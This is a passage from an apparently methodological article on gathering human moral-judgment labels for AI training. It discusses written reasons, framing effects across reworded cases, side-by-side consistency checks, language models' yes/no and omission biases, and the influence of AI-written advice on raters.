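If a collector had kept only the sufficient explanations in Hauser and colleagues' first comparison, about 99 of the 597 people (17 percent) would have remained, and people who had read moral philosophy would have been overrepresented. Among the 330, 41 percent of philosophy readers gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27 percent of the rest. These rates imply that philosophy readers made up about 21 percent of the 330 but 29 percent of those who passed. The filter would probably also favor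 simple rules, because "killing is always wrong" is easier to write than an explanation of why Denise and Frank differ.

The loss would be smaller for ordinary labels, since explaining one verdict is easier than explaining a contrast between two. Some of the added assumptions may also have been people's real reasons. But a verdict that a rater can't explain may still reflect a sound principle. Hauser and colleagues compare moral judgment to language, where speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule. The verdict could also reflect a bias the rater hasn't noticed. The collector can learn more by altering one feature of the case and checking whether verdicts change.

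### Agreement on labels and agreement on reasons

Raters may agree on a verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models label 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset. Three of five raters judged each case. For three of the five types of case, they also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Pairs of raters gave the same final label 88 percent of the time.

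When raters could select several moral principles, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping, the researchers measured the overlap between two raters as

overlap = (principles both selected) ÷ (principles either selected)

If one rater selects harm and respect and another selects harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. The average overlap between raters was 0.42 for everyday wrongs and 0.27 for cases about duties and excuses. Between raters and the seven models, it was 0.35 and 0.24. Much of the disagreement between people and models therefore also exists among people, at least in this small pool of raters with similar Central European backgrounds.

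Some differences were systematic, though. In one case, a driver says he needn't pay a toll because he stole the car. All the raters and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. If the driver had said he borrowed the car, the excuse would still be irrelevant, but someone who had rejected the original only because of the theft might accept it. The study didn't test whether models make this mistake, and a developer who saw only the final labels would have no warning of it.

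### Turning reasons into scores

OpenAI's CoVal dataset records what people want from an AI answer as well as which answer they prefer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. For each of up to 20 requests, participants ranked four chatbot answers, then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. Some criteria conflict with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the chatbot should leave out religious commentary, and another is that it should include Islamic context.

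The researchers used the criteria to score new answers. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per request.

The scores were tested on 140 requests with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. The second figure is higher partly because combining rankings averages out differences between people that no single score could predict.

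These results show that the criteria contain information about people's preferences, including those of people who didn't help write them, but not that stating criteria removed any bias. Participants ranked the original answers before they saw or wrote criteria, and the study had no comparison group to show whether the exercise would change later rankings. If most raters share a prejudice, their criteria can express it and still predict their choices well. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. The benefit of written criteria is that a critic can read them and object to a particular one.

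### What written reasons cost

Ng and colleagues asked the reasons group to explain only five of its 48 answers, chosen at random. Participants didn't know which five, so they had a motive to prepare for all of them. If a verdict takes 10 seconds and a written reason takes a minute, 48 verdicts take 8 minutes with no reasons, 13 minutes with five and 56 minutes with a reason for each.

Fluent raters can gain extra influence. In CoVal's full scoring, a criterion rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as one written and rated by a single person, if the two have the same average rating. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unclear criteria, which makes the data more usable but probably reduces the influence of people who write less clearly. A collector can limit both problems by counting every rater's verdict equally, whatever they write, and by letting raters explain their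 verdicts in their own language.

Raters may also choose the answer that is easiest to defend. In *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A rater who thinks Anna should get the kidney may choose Ben because "he waited longer" is easier to defend than "her drinking shouldn't count." To check for this, the collector can ask some raters for a private verdict without reasons and compare their choices with those of raters who had to give reasons.

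A rater can also paste the case into a chatbot and submit its explanation. The dataset would then record a machine's reasons, and perhaps its verdict, as a person's. In Machidon and colleagues' study, respect made up 26 percent of the principles that commercial models selected to explain everyday wrongs, compared with 18 percent for raters. The models cited promise-keeping and honesty less often than raters did. A similar shift across a whole batch could be a warning sign, but it can't identify which raters used a chatbot. Questioning raters in a live call makes copying harder, but an interviewer who frowns at an answer reveals the audience's views.

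## Putting the same case in several wordings

Written reasons rarely show whether the wording of a case influenced a verdict, because a rater who has read only one description can't know how they would have answered another. A collector can find out by describing the same facts in two or more ways and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the collector can average, flag or discard them. Averaging loses the fewest labels, but it removes a framing effect only when the wordings shift verdicts by equal amounts in opposite directions.

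### Writing matched versions

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known pair of wordings in 1981, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman modeled the disease case they gave to philosophers on it. The disease threatened 600 lives, and participants chose between a certain program and a gamble. 72 percent preferred the certain program when they read that it would save 200 people, but only 22 percent did when they read that 400 would die.

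A collector could vary the kidney case in similar ways:

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | Anna has a 90 percent chance of surviving surgery. | Anna has a 10 percent chance of dying in surgery. |
| Action or omission | Ben will get the kidney unless the surgeon steps in. Should she step in and give it to Anna? | Anna will get the kidney unless the surgeon steps in. Should she step in and give it to Ben? |
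| Actor or observer | You are the surgeon. May you choose Anna? | Dr. Patel is the surgeon. May he choose Anna? |
| Yes and no reversed | Do you approve of giving Anna the kidney? | Do you oppose giving Anna the kidney? |

A rater who favors Anna should answer yes to the action version and no to the omission version, and a rater who favors Ben should do the reverse. A rater who answers no to both leaves the kidney with whoever was already going to get it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, call answering no to both versions omission bias and answering yes to both action bias. One of their cases concerns an injured deer. In one version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering only if the driver says so. In the other, the friend will do it unless the driver objects.

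Answering no to both wordings shows bias only if the collector's standard treats acting and not acting as equivalent. A rater may believe that a surgeon needs a stronger reason to overturn an allocation than to leave it alone, and could then answer no both times on principle. The collector should decide whether the two are equivalent before seeing any verdicts.

### Checking that the facts are the same

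Two wordings of a case can state the same facts and still leave raters with different beliefs, for example when people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved".

The actor and observer versions are the most doubtful as rewordings of the same case. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, cites an experiment in which 65 percent of participants said it was permissible for "you" to kill one person to save five, and 90 percent said it was permissible for "John" to do so. She argues that this may not be a framing effect. People know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely feelings afterwards, but nothing about John's, so they may be judging two different situations.

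A rewording can also leave out information. According to the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*, earlier trolley studies asked a yes/no question about only one option. Kusev and colleagues described both, asking people to choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one. If people answer the two formats differently, the cause may be the added information rather than the framing.

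The word for the verdict should also stay the same across wordings. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) compared "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" across 15 vignettes. These words aren't synonyms, since a rater can think a surgeon chose wrongly but doesn't deserve blame.

To check a pair, the collector can give each version to a separate group and ask only about the facts: how likely Anna is to survive, what happens if the surgeon does nothing, and whether she has the authority to step in. If the groups answer differently, the collector should write the missing fact into both versions and test again. If raters seem to doubt a stated outcome, the collector can vary how firmly the case states it. For example, *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* gave 138 people dilemmas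 in which someone "will" die, and 134 others the same dilemmas with numerical probabilities such as a 100 percent chance.

Dropping raters who get the facts wrong, instead of doing this work, can leave the two groups no longer comparable. If "chance of dying" leads more people to misjudge the odds, dropping them removes different kinds of people from each group.

### How large framing effects are

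McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 published experiments with 49,564 participants that compared descriptions in terms of gains and in terms of losses. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50, which would turn 50 percent approval under one wording into about 69 percent under the other. The average was the same online and in person, so the effect probably applies to crowd workers too.

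Publication bias accounts for part of this. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and many results were right at the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers added 93 hypothetical missing studies, the average effect fell to 0.22, which would raise 50 percent to about 59 percent. The same kind of correction reduced the published effect of disgust to roughly zero, so the evidence for framing effects is stronger.

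It is less clear how far the average applies to ordinary moral cases. By the researchers' counts, about 85 percent of the effect sizes come from the disease problem or close variants of it, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Results from trolley cases are mixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that "kill" and "save" wordings strongly influenced answers, but that wording and order effects weren't always large and didn't always appear. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports no significant difference in the choices of 1,040 people who faced a trolley dilemma. A collector should therefore measure the effect on the cases they are labeling.

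### How many verdicts survive a new wording

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that most verdicts would stay the same if the frame changed. If 88 percent of people given one frame and 66 percent of those given another hold some view, she takes the 22-point difference as the share of people whose verdict depended on the frame, and infers that the other 78 percent would have answered the same way under either. Across the significant effects in her table, an average of 80 percent of verdicts would stay the same, though most of these effects come from order rather than wording. She also expects verdicts on everyday cases to be steadier than verdicts on dilemmas, because people have firmer opinions about everyday cases.

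Her subtraction gives the smallest share of people who could have changed their verdict. Suppose 70 percent approve under one wording and 50 percent under another. If every change goes the same way, 20 percent of people change their verdict. But the same 20-point gap would appear if 50 percent approved only under the first wording and 30 percent only under the second, and then 80 percent would have changed.

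People do sometimes move in opposite directions, as her own table shows. In one dilemma, someone can shoot one person to save others. Among non-philosophers, 19 percent said shooting was obligatory when "you" held the gun and 53 percent when "Jim" did. Among philosophers, the figures were 36 and 9 percent. An equal mix of the two groups would show a gap of only 3.5 points between the two wordings, even though at least 30 percent of its members would have changed their verdict.

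Settling the dispute requires data on how the same people judge a case under both wordings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, collected such data for four types of framing effect. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. That conclusion covers only some judgments, so Demaree-Cotton could still be right about everyday cases.

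### Three ways to use the versions

Suppose raters judge whether the surgeon may give the kidney to Anna. When the case mentions her 90 percent chance of surviving, 70 percent approve. When it mentions her 10 percent chance of dying, 50 percent approve. Suppose also that 100 raters who judged both versions would answer like this:

| | Approve in "dying" version | Reject in "dying" version |
|---|---|---|
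| Approve in "surviving" version | 45 | 25 |
| Reject in "surviving" version | 5 | 25 |

The cheapest method is to split the versions among raters at random and average the two approval rates, which gives 60 percent. The collector learns that the rates differ by 20 points, but not that 30 raters in 100 would have changed their verdict. The collector should average the rates rather than pool the verdicts, because pooling would give 65 percent if three times as many raters happened to see the "surviving" version. The collector must also attach the 60 percent label to both texts, because a model that trains on 70 percent for one and 50 percent for the other will learn the framing effect.

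Showing both versions to every rater requires twice as many verdicts per rater, but it records the whole table and identifies the 30 raters whose verdicts changed. Some of those changes are noise, possibly nearly half if the 14 percent reversal rate that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for repeated dilemmas also holds here. The collector therefore needs a control group that reads the same version twice.

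Raters may also copy their first answer, which would hide the framing effect. Most people who judged both Chip and Tyrone did this. Waiting several days between versions will help, and so will showing each version first to half the raters. If the second answers still look like copies, averaging only the first answers gives the same result as the split design.

The strictest method keeps only the raters who gave the same verdict under both wordings. That leaves 45 approvals and 25 rejections, or 64 percent approval, and discards 30 raters. Many of those 30 probably found the case close, so the collector loses some of the most informative verdicts. The 64 percent is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how many people change their verdict as well as on what they think of the case. With the same approval rates of 70 and 50 percent, approval among the remaining raters could be anywhere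 from 62.5 percent, if all the changes went one way, to 100 percent, if as many people as possible changed.

Filtering also lets through anyone who clicks "approve" on everything, unless one version reverses the question. Filtering makes more sense for a test set, where the developer wants a small number of clear answers, than for training data.

### What averaging can't fix

Let t be the share of raters who would approve if the wording had no influence. Suppose the "surviving" version raises approval by p points and the "dying" version lowers it by q. Then

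gap between versions = p + q

average of versions = t + (p − q)/2

The data show that p + q is 20, but not how the 20 points divide between p and q. If each wording moves verdicts by 10 points, the average of 60 is correct. If raters understand the "surviving" version properly and the word "dying" merely frightens them, p is 0 and t is 70, so averaging replaces a correct label with one that is 10 points too low.

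Both versions can also mislead raters in the same direction. Each gives only Anna's odds, and raters might assume that Ben's are worse. If that assumption raises approval by 30 points in one version and 10 in the other, then t is 40, which is below both results. Averaging would not reveal this error, but raters' answers to the factual questions might.

A third version that gives both figures ("of 100 patients like Anna, 90 survive and 10 die") can help locate the problem. If 69 percent approve of it, the "dying" version looks like the outlier. *Moral judgment reloaded* takes a similar approach to trolley-style cases. Its dilemmas use both "kill" and "save" in the description and neither in the question, and they mention the cost and the benefit together. A balanced text isn't automatically neutral, though, and the choice of versions affects the result. If the collector adds another optimistic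 wording with 70 percent approval, the average rises from 60 to 63. Asking raters to think harder is unlikely to help, since reflection didn't significantly reduce the framing effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured.

### Wording biases in language models

A model can have wording biases that its human raters don't share. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave language models 13 pairs of action and omission cases. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people do. The models also gave the same answer to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" far more often than human sensitivity to wording would predict.

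Lee and colleagues extended the omission test to 218 pairs and eight models, most of them small or a generation or more behind the leaders. The table shows five of them:

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

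A coin toss would favor the same outcome half the time, so the first two models were less consistent than chance. Gemini's low omission bias is weak evidence of consistency, because the model often intervened in both versions. The cases were also unusually hard. The researchers kept only those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. Omission bias averaged about 30 percent on these cases and 12 percent on a sample of the cases they discarded.

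The researchers then tried four prompts. Omission bias fell on average when the model reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle before answering. It rose when the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and when it imagined the reversed version. The researchers suspect that a model whose first answer is to do nothing then rationalizes that answer. The two prompts that reduced omission bias also made answers more consistent overall, but they increased action bias.

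Newer models have such biases too. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 1.35 million trials. Let p₊ be the chance that a model supports the consequentialist option when "yes" means support, and p₋ the chance when "no" means support. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull toward "yes" = p₊ − p₋

A model with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 has a stance and a pull of 0.4 each. The stance is the average of the two chances, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so taking the stance makes the same correction as averaging across raters.

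Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had a pull of −0.91, which means it said "no" to almost everything. Huang also varied the order of the options and traced −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of only −0.08 and would have passed a test that used only yes/no questions. But when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42.

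Huang also let models state their decision in their own words and had a second model classify the answer. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3 percent of answers and never assigned opposite verdicts when both found a clear commitment. The verdicts typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales. This gives developers who use a language model as a rater a practical way to avoid fixed answer options.

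### Training a model to ignore the wording

A developer can also build consistency into training. If s₁ and s₂ are two wordings of one case, and p(s) is the model's probability of approving, the developer adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = λ × (p(s₁) − p(s₂))²

Suppose two wordings of the same case have approval labels of 70 and 50 percent. A model trained without a consistency penalty (λ = 0) learns 0.7 for one and 0.5 for the other. As λ grows, both probabilities approach 0.6. The developer could get the same result by giving both texts the average label, but the penalty also works on cases that nobody has labeled. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is a reward whenever the model's answers to two wordings match.

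The developer has to count two answers as matching when they favor the same outcome. In the deer case, a consistent model answers yes to one version and no to the other, so rewarding the same word both times would train omission bias into the model. Consistency can't be the only goal either, because a model that approves of everything, however it is worded, incurs no penalty. To prevent this, the developer needs the human labels and contrasting pairs in which a relevant fact changes and the answer should change too. If Anna's chance of survival drops from 90 to 40 percent, a model that gives the same verdict may have learned to ignore the odds.

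Lee and colleagues tested only prompts and left training methods to future work. A fair test of a training method would train the model on some kinds of rewording, such as gains versus losses, and measure consistency on others, such as action versus omission. Otherwise the model may have learned only to match the kinds of pairs it was trained on.

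## Showing related cases side by side and asking for consistency

A rater who judges a case the same way in every wording can still contradict that verdict when judging a similar case. Suppose a rater says that the surgeon may count Anna's heavy drinking against her, but later says that a surgeon may not count motorcycle racing against Carla, who lost her kidneys in a crash. If all that matters is that both women knowingly risked their health, the verdicts conflict. People who see such cases on one screen remove many of these conflicts. But they can do so by changing either verdict, and seeing the cases together also changes which features influence their judgments.

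### Collecting verdicts separately, then together

Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge related cases one at a time, and joint evaluation when they judge them together on one screen. A collector can combine the two:

- Write pairs of cases that differ only in a feature the chosen standard treats as irrelevant, and record the reason for treating it that way.
- Collect a verdict on each case in random order, with unrelated cases in between, so that raters are less likely to copy their first answer.
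- Randomly assign some raters to see each pair on one screen. Let them keep both verdicts, change either one, or explain why the cases differ.
- Have the other raters judge the same cases again one at a time.

A screen that shows related cases side by side invites what the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call "moral consistency reasoning". Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells their main example, from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter, collapses at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother reluctantly decides to hand him over, because the Nazis will murder her family if they discover him. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of that family surrendering Marius repels her, and she can find no morally relevant difference between the two young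 men, so the family helps Jan.

Campbell and Kumar call her first two verdicts practically inconsistent, meaning they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. The verdicts did not logically contradict each other, because they concerned different people. She resolved the conflict without stating the general principle that reflective equilibrium would have required.

Paulo applies the method to Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their suit, but that they may buy luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad. Someone who notices the similarity might suggest that distance explains the difference. If distance doesn't seem morally relevant on reflection, the conflict feels uncomfortable, and the person can either revise the less tenable verdict or look for another difference. They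 might say that nobody else can save the drowning child, whereas many people could feed the starving one. Singer tests this by imagining bystanders at the pond who do nothing. If the duty to rescue the child remains, the number of possible helpers can't explain the difference.

### How much inconsistency people remove

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) measured how often people resolve such conflicts. In the main experiment, 1,313 participants judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, using a six-point scale. If a and b are the answers to the two cases in a pair, then

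inconsistency score = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₅ − b₅|

The score runs from 0 to 25. Someone who answers 5 and 2 on one pair and matches on the other four scores 3.

At first, participants rated the two cases differently in 62 percent of the pairs. That figure includes differences of a single point, and the average gap in the inconsistent pairs was only about 1.7 points. Some of this inconsistency must be noise, because people's ratings vary even when they see the same case twice.

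Participants then judged the cases again in one of three ways:

| Second round | Average score before | Average score after | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time again | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Side by side, after a prompt to check their first answers for consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

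Participants who saw the side-by-side screen resolved 52 percent of their inconsistent pairs, but the first group, who were simply asked again, resolved 38 percent. Without that group, a collector would credit the screen with the full 52 percent. Chance explains part of the 38 percent, because some answers that differ by accident will match by accident the next time. But chance should also make some matching answers differ, so it can't easily explain why the whole group's average score fell from 5.11 to 3.68. These participants had already read both cases in every pair, and some probably noticed the resemblance on their own.

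The 15-point advantage of the side-by-side screen over re-asking was statistically significant (d = 0.27). A collector would need about 215 raters in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The further 10 points from the prompt were not significant (p = 0.069), and the prompt didn't increase the share of pairs that participants fully resolved. If we calculate the reductions from the group averages instead of averaging each person's percentage, they are 42 percent without the prompt and 46 percent with it. The prompt may still have a small effect, but the case for including it is weak.

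Participants who openly recognized an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it in place, and others became more consistent without recognizing one. Even when the cases were shown side by side, the gap between verdicts stayed the same in a quarter of the inconsistent pairs. Some participants may have had a reason for the difference, while others may have matched their answers because they guessed the researchers wanted them to. The score doesn't distinguish changes made for that reason from changes made after reconsidering the cases. Because it uses absolute differences, it also doesn't show which verdict changed.

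### Having raters check each other

*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* reports that people spot other people's inconsistencies more readily than their own. To find out why, Luptáková and colleagues made some participants socially accountable for their judgments, which should have weakened any motive to overlook their own lapses. This made no difference. In the first of their two experiments, they also found the same gap for nonmoral judgments, so a wish to appear morally good can't be the whole explanation.

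LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025) suggests asking other people to scrutinize our moral views instead of only trying to be more self-critical. Someone collecting labels could show one rater's verdicts on Anna and Carla to a second rater, who says whether the verdicts conflict and why. The first rater would then read the comment and decide what to change.

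The second rater may also see conflicts that aren't there, because someone who counts Anna's drinking but not Carla's racing may have a reason the second rater doesn't know. Luptáková and colleagues tested whether limited insight into other people's reasoning explained their result and found no support for it. But they measured limited insight as low confidence, and people can be confident about reasons they have misunderstood. The first rater should therefore be free to reject the comment, and the collector should hide the second rater's verdicts so that the first rater doesn't copy them.

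### Which verdict gives way

The order of the cases can influence which verdict people revise. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, people who rated pushing first judged flipping the switch more harshly and were more likely to give both acts the same rating. Their later test of philosophers found the same pattern. Someone who starts with the switch could equally conclude that pushing is acceptable, but that happens less often.

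Campbell and Kumar take such order effects as evidence that people reason their way to consistency. Rehren and Blunden (2024) doubt this in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*. They point out that the 2012 effect was only half a point on a seven-point scale, and that psychologists have other explanations for it. For example, people may carry over their picture of how one event causes another from the first dilemma to the second without noticing a conflict. Rehren and Blunden also know of no research on whether changes produced by consistency reasoning last. A collector could check by asking about Anna and Carla again a month later, on separate screens.

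A case can also change someone's mind about a principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) gave people a dilemma in which nearly everyone thought it inappropriate to do what would produce the most good. This verdict conflicted with a consequentialist principle the participants had strongly endorsed. Afterwards they believed the principle less, although they could instead have restored consistency by changing their verdict.

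The pressure to be consistent can also give an arbitrary first answer too much influence. Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* imagines Carol, who says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get 5 years in prison. Someone then asks her about a wealthy banker who steals $10 million. Her first thought is about 10 years, but she remembers her previous answer and says life. If she had been asked about the banker first, she might have said 10 years for him and then a few weeks for the homeless person, which would be just as consistent.

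### How comparison changes what matters

Showing cases side by side can favor one kind of moral consideration. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked 48 students to rate the decisions of fictional government officials in seven problems. In one, an epidemic threatens 600 children. Julie won't use a vaccine that would kill some of them, so all 600 die. Rich calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 children and uses it anyway. The students first rated each decision separately. About two months later, 32 of them returned and rated both decisions together.

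When the students judged the decisions separately, they reliably preferred the harmful action with the better outcome in five of the seven problems. When they judged the decisions together, they preferred it in all seven. Many students had said that no benefit could justify certain harms, and when judging separately they approved less of officials who caused those harms (4.3 on an eight-point scale, compared with 5.4 for other harms). When judging together, they clearly favored the better outcome even for those harms. But every student judged the decisions separately first, and nobody did so twice, so part of the change might have come from seeing the problems again.

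Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, randomly assigned their 300 participants to the formats. One group could flip a switch to divert a boxcar from three workers toward one, and 75.5 percent said they would. A second group could open a trap door to drop a man in front of a boxcar and save five people, and 41 percent said they would. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time for only one switch, and 18 percent chose to divert.

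Most of that fall from 75.5 to 18 percent doesn't show a change of mind. Someone willing to use either switch would naturally save five people instead of three. If everyone willing to drop the man would also divert the boxcar, we can calculate what the third group would have chosen had its moral views been the same as those of the other two:

| Choice | Predicted from separate answers | Actual choice when facing both |
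|---|---|---|
| Drop one man to save five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar to save three | 34.5% | 18% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37% |

The share of people taking the middle position fell by about 16 percentage points, and most of them switched to doing nothing. In a repeat with about 200 people, 23 percent chose diverting, compared with a predicted 46 percent, and nearly all the difference again went to doing nothing. The people who switched now treated the two cases alike, mostly by rejecting both acts rather than accepting both. Someone collecting labels this way would see more consistent answers from each rater and possibly a sharper split between raters.

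Some people may have done nothing because choosing between two killings was hard. In the repeat, and in another version about what participants *should* do, the researchers asked them to suppose their first choice was unavailable. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the boxcar. So people who seemed to reject all killing mostly preferred the better outcome when they had to act.

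Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found that judging two acts together rather than separately can reverse how people rank them. In six studies with a total of 719 participants, people who judged the acts separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who judged both acts together rated the direct killing as better. Participants also favored the direct killing more often in a matching task, which typically asks people to fill in a number that would make two options equally good, than when they chose between the acts. So even when a collector shows both acts together, the choice of what to ask about them can change the label.

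Joint evaluation is sometimes clearly better. Bartels describes an experiment in which people offered more money for 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup than other people offered for 8 ounces in a large, partly empty one. People who saw both servings offered more for the larger one, which is sensible because it contains more ice cream. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe a less clear example about pay. People who see one job offer at a time prefer a $75,000 salary when similar candidates get the same amount to an $85,000 salary when similar candidates get $95,000. People who see both offers prefer the larger salary. Comparing the offers may have corrected a mistake or led people to neglect fairness. Most moral cases are closer to the salary example, because people disagree about which of the competing features should count.

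### Two ways to become consistent

The rater who counted drinking against Anna but not racing against Carla can become consistent by counting both or by counting neither. Here are invented results for 100 raters, 40 of whom start with that combination:

| Raters who count | First verdicts | If the 40 decide that racing counts too | If the 40 decide that drinking doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 70 | 30 |
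| Neither | 25 | 25 | 65 |
| Drinking only | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing only | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Consistency rises from 55 to 95 percent in both outcomes. But 70 percent of raters would hold Anna's drinking against her in one outcome, and only 30 percent would in the other. A developer who used the majority labels would therefore train a model to count her drinking against her in the first outcome but not in the second.

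Consistency requires only that the verdicts match, so it can't determine which of these outcomes is right. "You don't count racing, so don't count drinking" has the same form as "You count drinking, so count racing." Similarly, Marius's mother could have concluded that a family in Oslo should surrender her son too, and her verdicts would have been just as consistent.

To follow Campbell and Kumar's advice to revise the less tenable verdict, raters need some other way to tell which one that is. A collector can ask raters how confident they are in each verdict before showing them the two cases together, then check whether they usually give up the one they were less sure of. If they do, they aren't just following the order on the screen. But confidence can come from the bias itself. Marius's mother was surest about the case involving her own child, where most people would expect her to be partial.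 Her certainty led her to protect a stranger, but a rater who is most certain about excusing their own party's volunteer could reason the same way and end up excusing theft by everyone.

### When the cases aren't equivalent

The collector may also be wrong to treat the two cases as equivalent. Heavy drinking may make a transplant less likely to succeed, while past motorcycle racing may not. A rater who cares about whether the transplant succeeds can then consistently count the drinking and ignore the racing. The collector can remove this difference by stating in both cases that the doctors expect the same result. If raters still treat Anna and Carla differently, they may think that addiction makes drinking less of a choice than racing, or they may just dislike drinkers. Their explanations would help show which.

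Adding facts can't settle some disputes about whether two cases are morally equivalent. Someone who would divert the boxcar but not drop the man may be consistently following the principle of double effect, since only dropping him uses him as a means. A data collector who marks this pair of answers as an error has rejected that principle before seeing any data.

Seeing cases side by side may make raters less likely to apply principles they can't explain. Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that joint evaluation moves people toward principles they can easily put into words, such as "save the most lives" or "do no harm." Few of the people Hauser and colleagues tested could explain a distinction based on double effect, even when their verdicts fit it. A rater who senses a real difference between two cases but can't describe it may abandon the distinction when asked to be consistent. The screen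 should therefore include "These cases differ, but I can't say how" as an answer, and the collector should keep the verdicts from before the comparison.

To check whether raters are comparing the cases or just matching their answers, the collector can include contrasting pairs, like those that stop a model from ignoring relevant facts. If raters' verdicts converge as much for two patients with very different chances of surviving surgery as they do for Anna and Carla, the collector should discard the revisions and keep the separate verdicts.

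## Showing raters AI-written considerations before they judge

A rater who senses a difference between Anna's drinking and Carla's racing, but can't describe it, might recognize it if a language model put it into words. A model can also point out a misread fact or an argument the rater hadn't thought of. But in several experiments, AI advice moved people's moral verdicts toward whatever it recommended, and people underestimated its influence. Anyone who collects labels with this kind of help has to find out whether it corrects raters' mistakes or only persuades them.

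### Five kinds of help

For the kidney case, the help could take any of these forms:

| Kind of help | What the rater might read | What it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| List of considerations | "Ben has waited four years and Anna one. The transplant should add 20 years to Anna's life and 12 to Ben's." | A fact the rater overlooked or misread |
| Arguments for both sides | One paragraph for Anna and one for Ben | A one-sided search for reasons |
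| Critique of a draft verdict | "You chose Ben for his long wait, but you ignored waiting time in a similar case." | A slip in this rater's own reasoning |
| Debate | Two models argue for different patients and answer each other | False claims in the help itself, if the opposing model exposes them |
| Recommendation | "The kidney should go to Ben." | Any error, provided the model judges better than the rater |

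A bare recommendation gives the rater nothing to check. If the rater defers to it, the database stores the model's verdict as a person's.

Even the list can favor one patient, for example by leaving out Anna's drinking. A model may also suggest options that the case doesn't offer, such as giving Ben this kidney and moving Anna to the top of the waiting list. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) found that adding compromises and reframed options to moral dilemmas changed people's judgments, and that people consistently preferred the compromises. A verdict given after such a suggestion is about a different case, so the collector should store it that way.

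### Advice that works in both directions

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one before the participant judged the switch or the footbridge dilemma.

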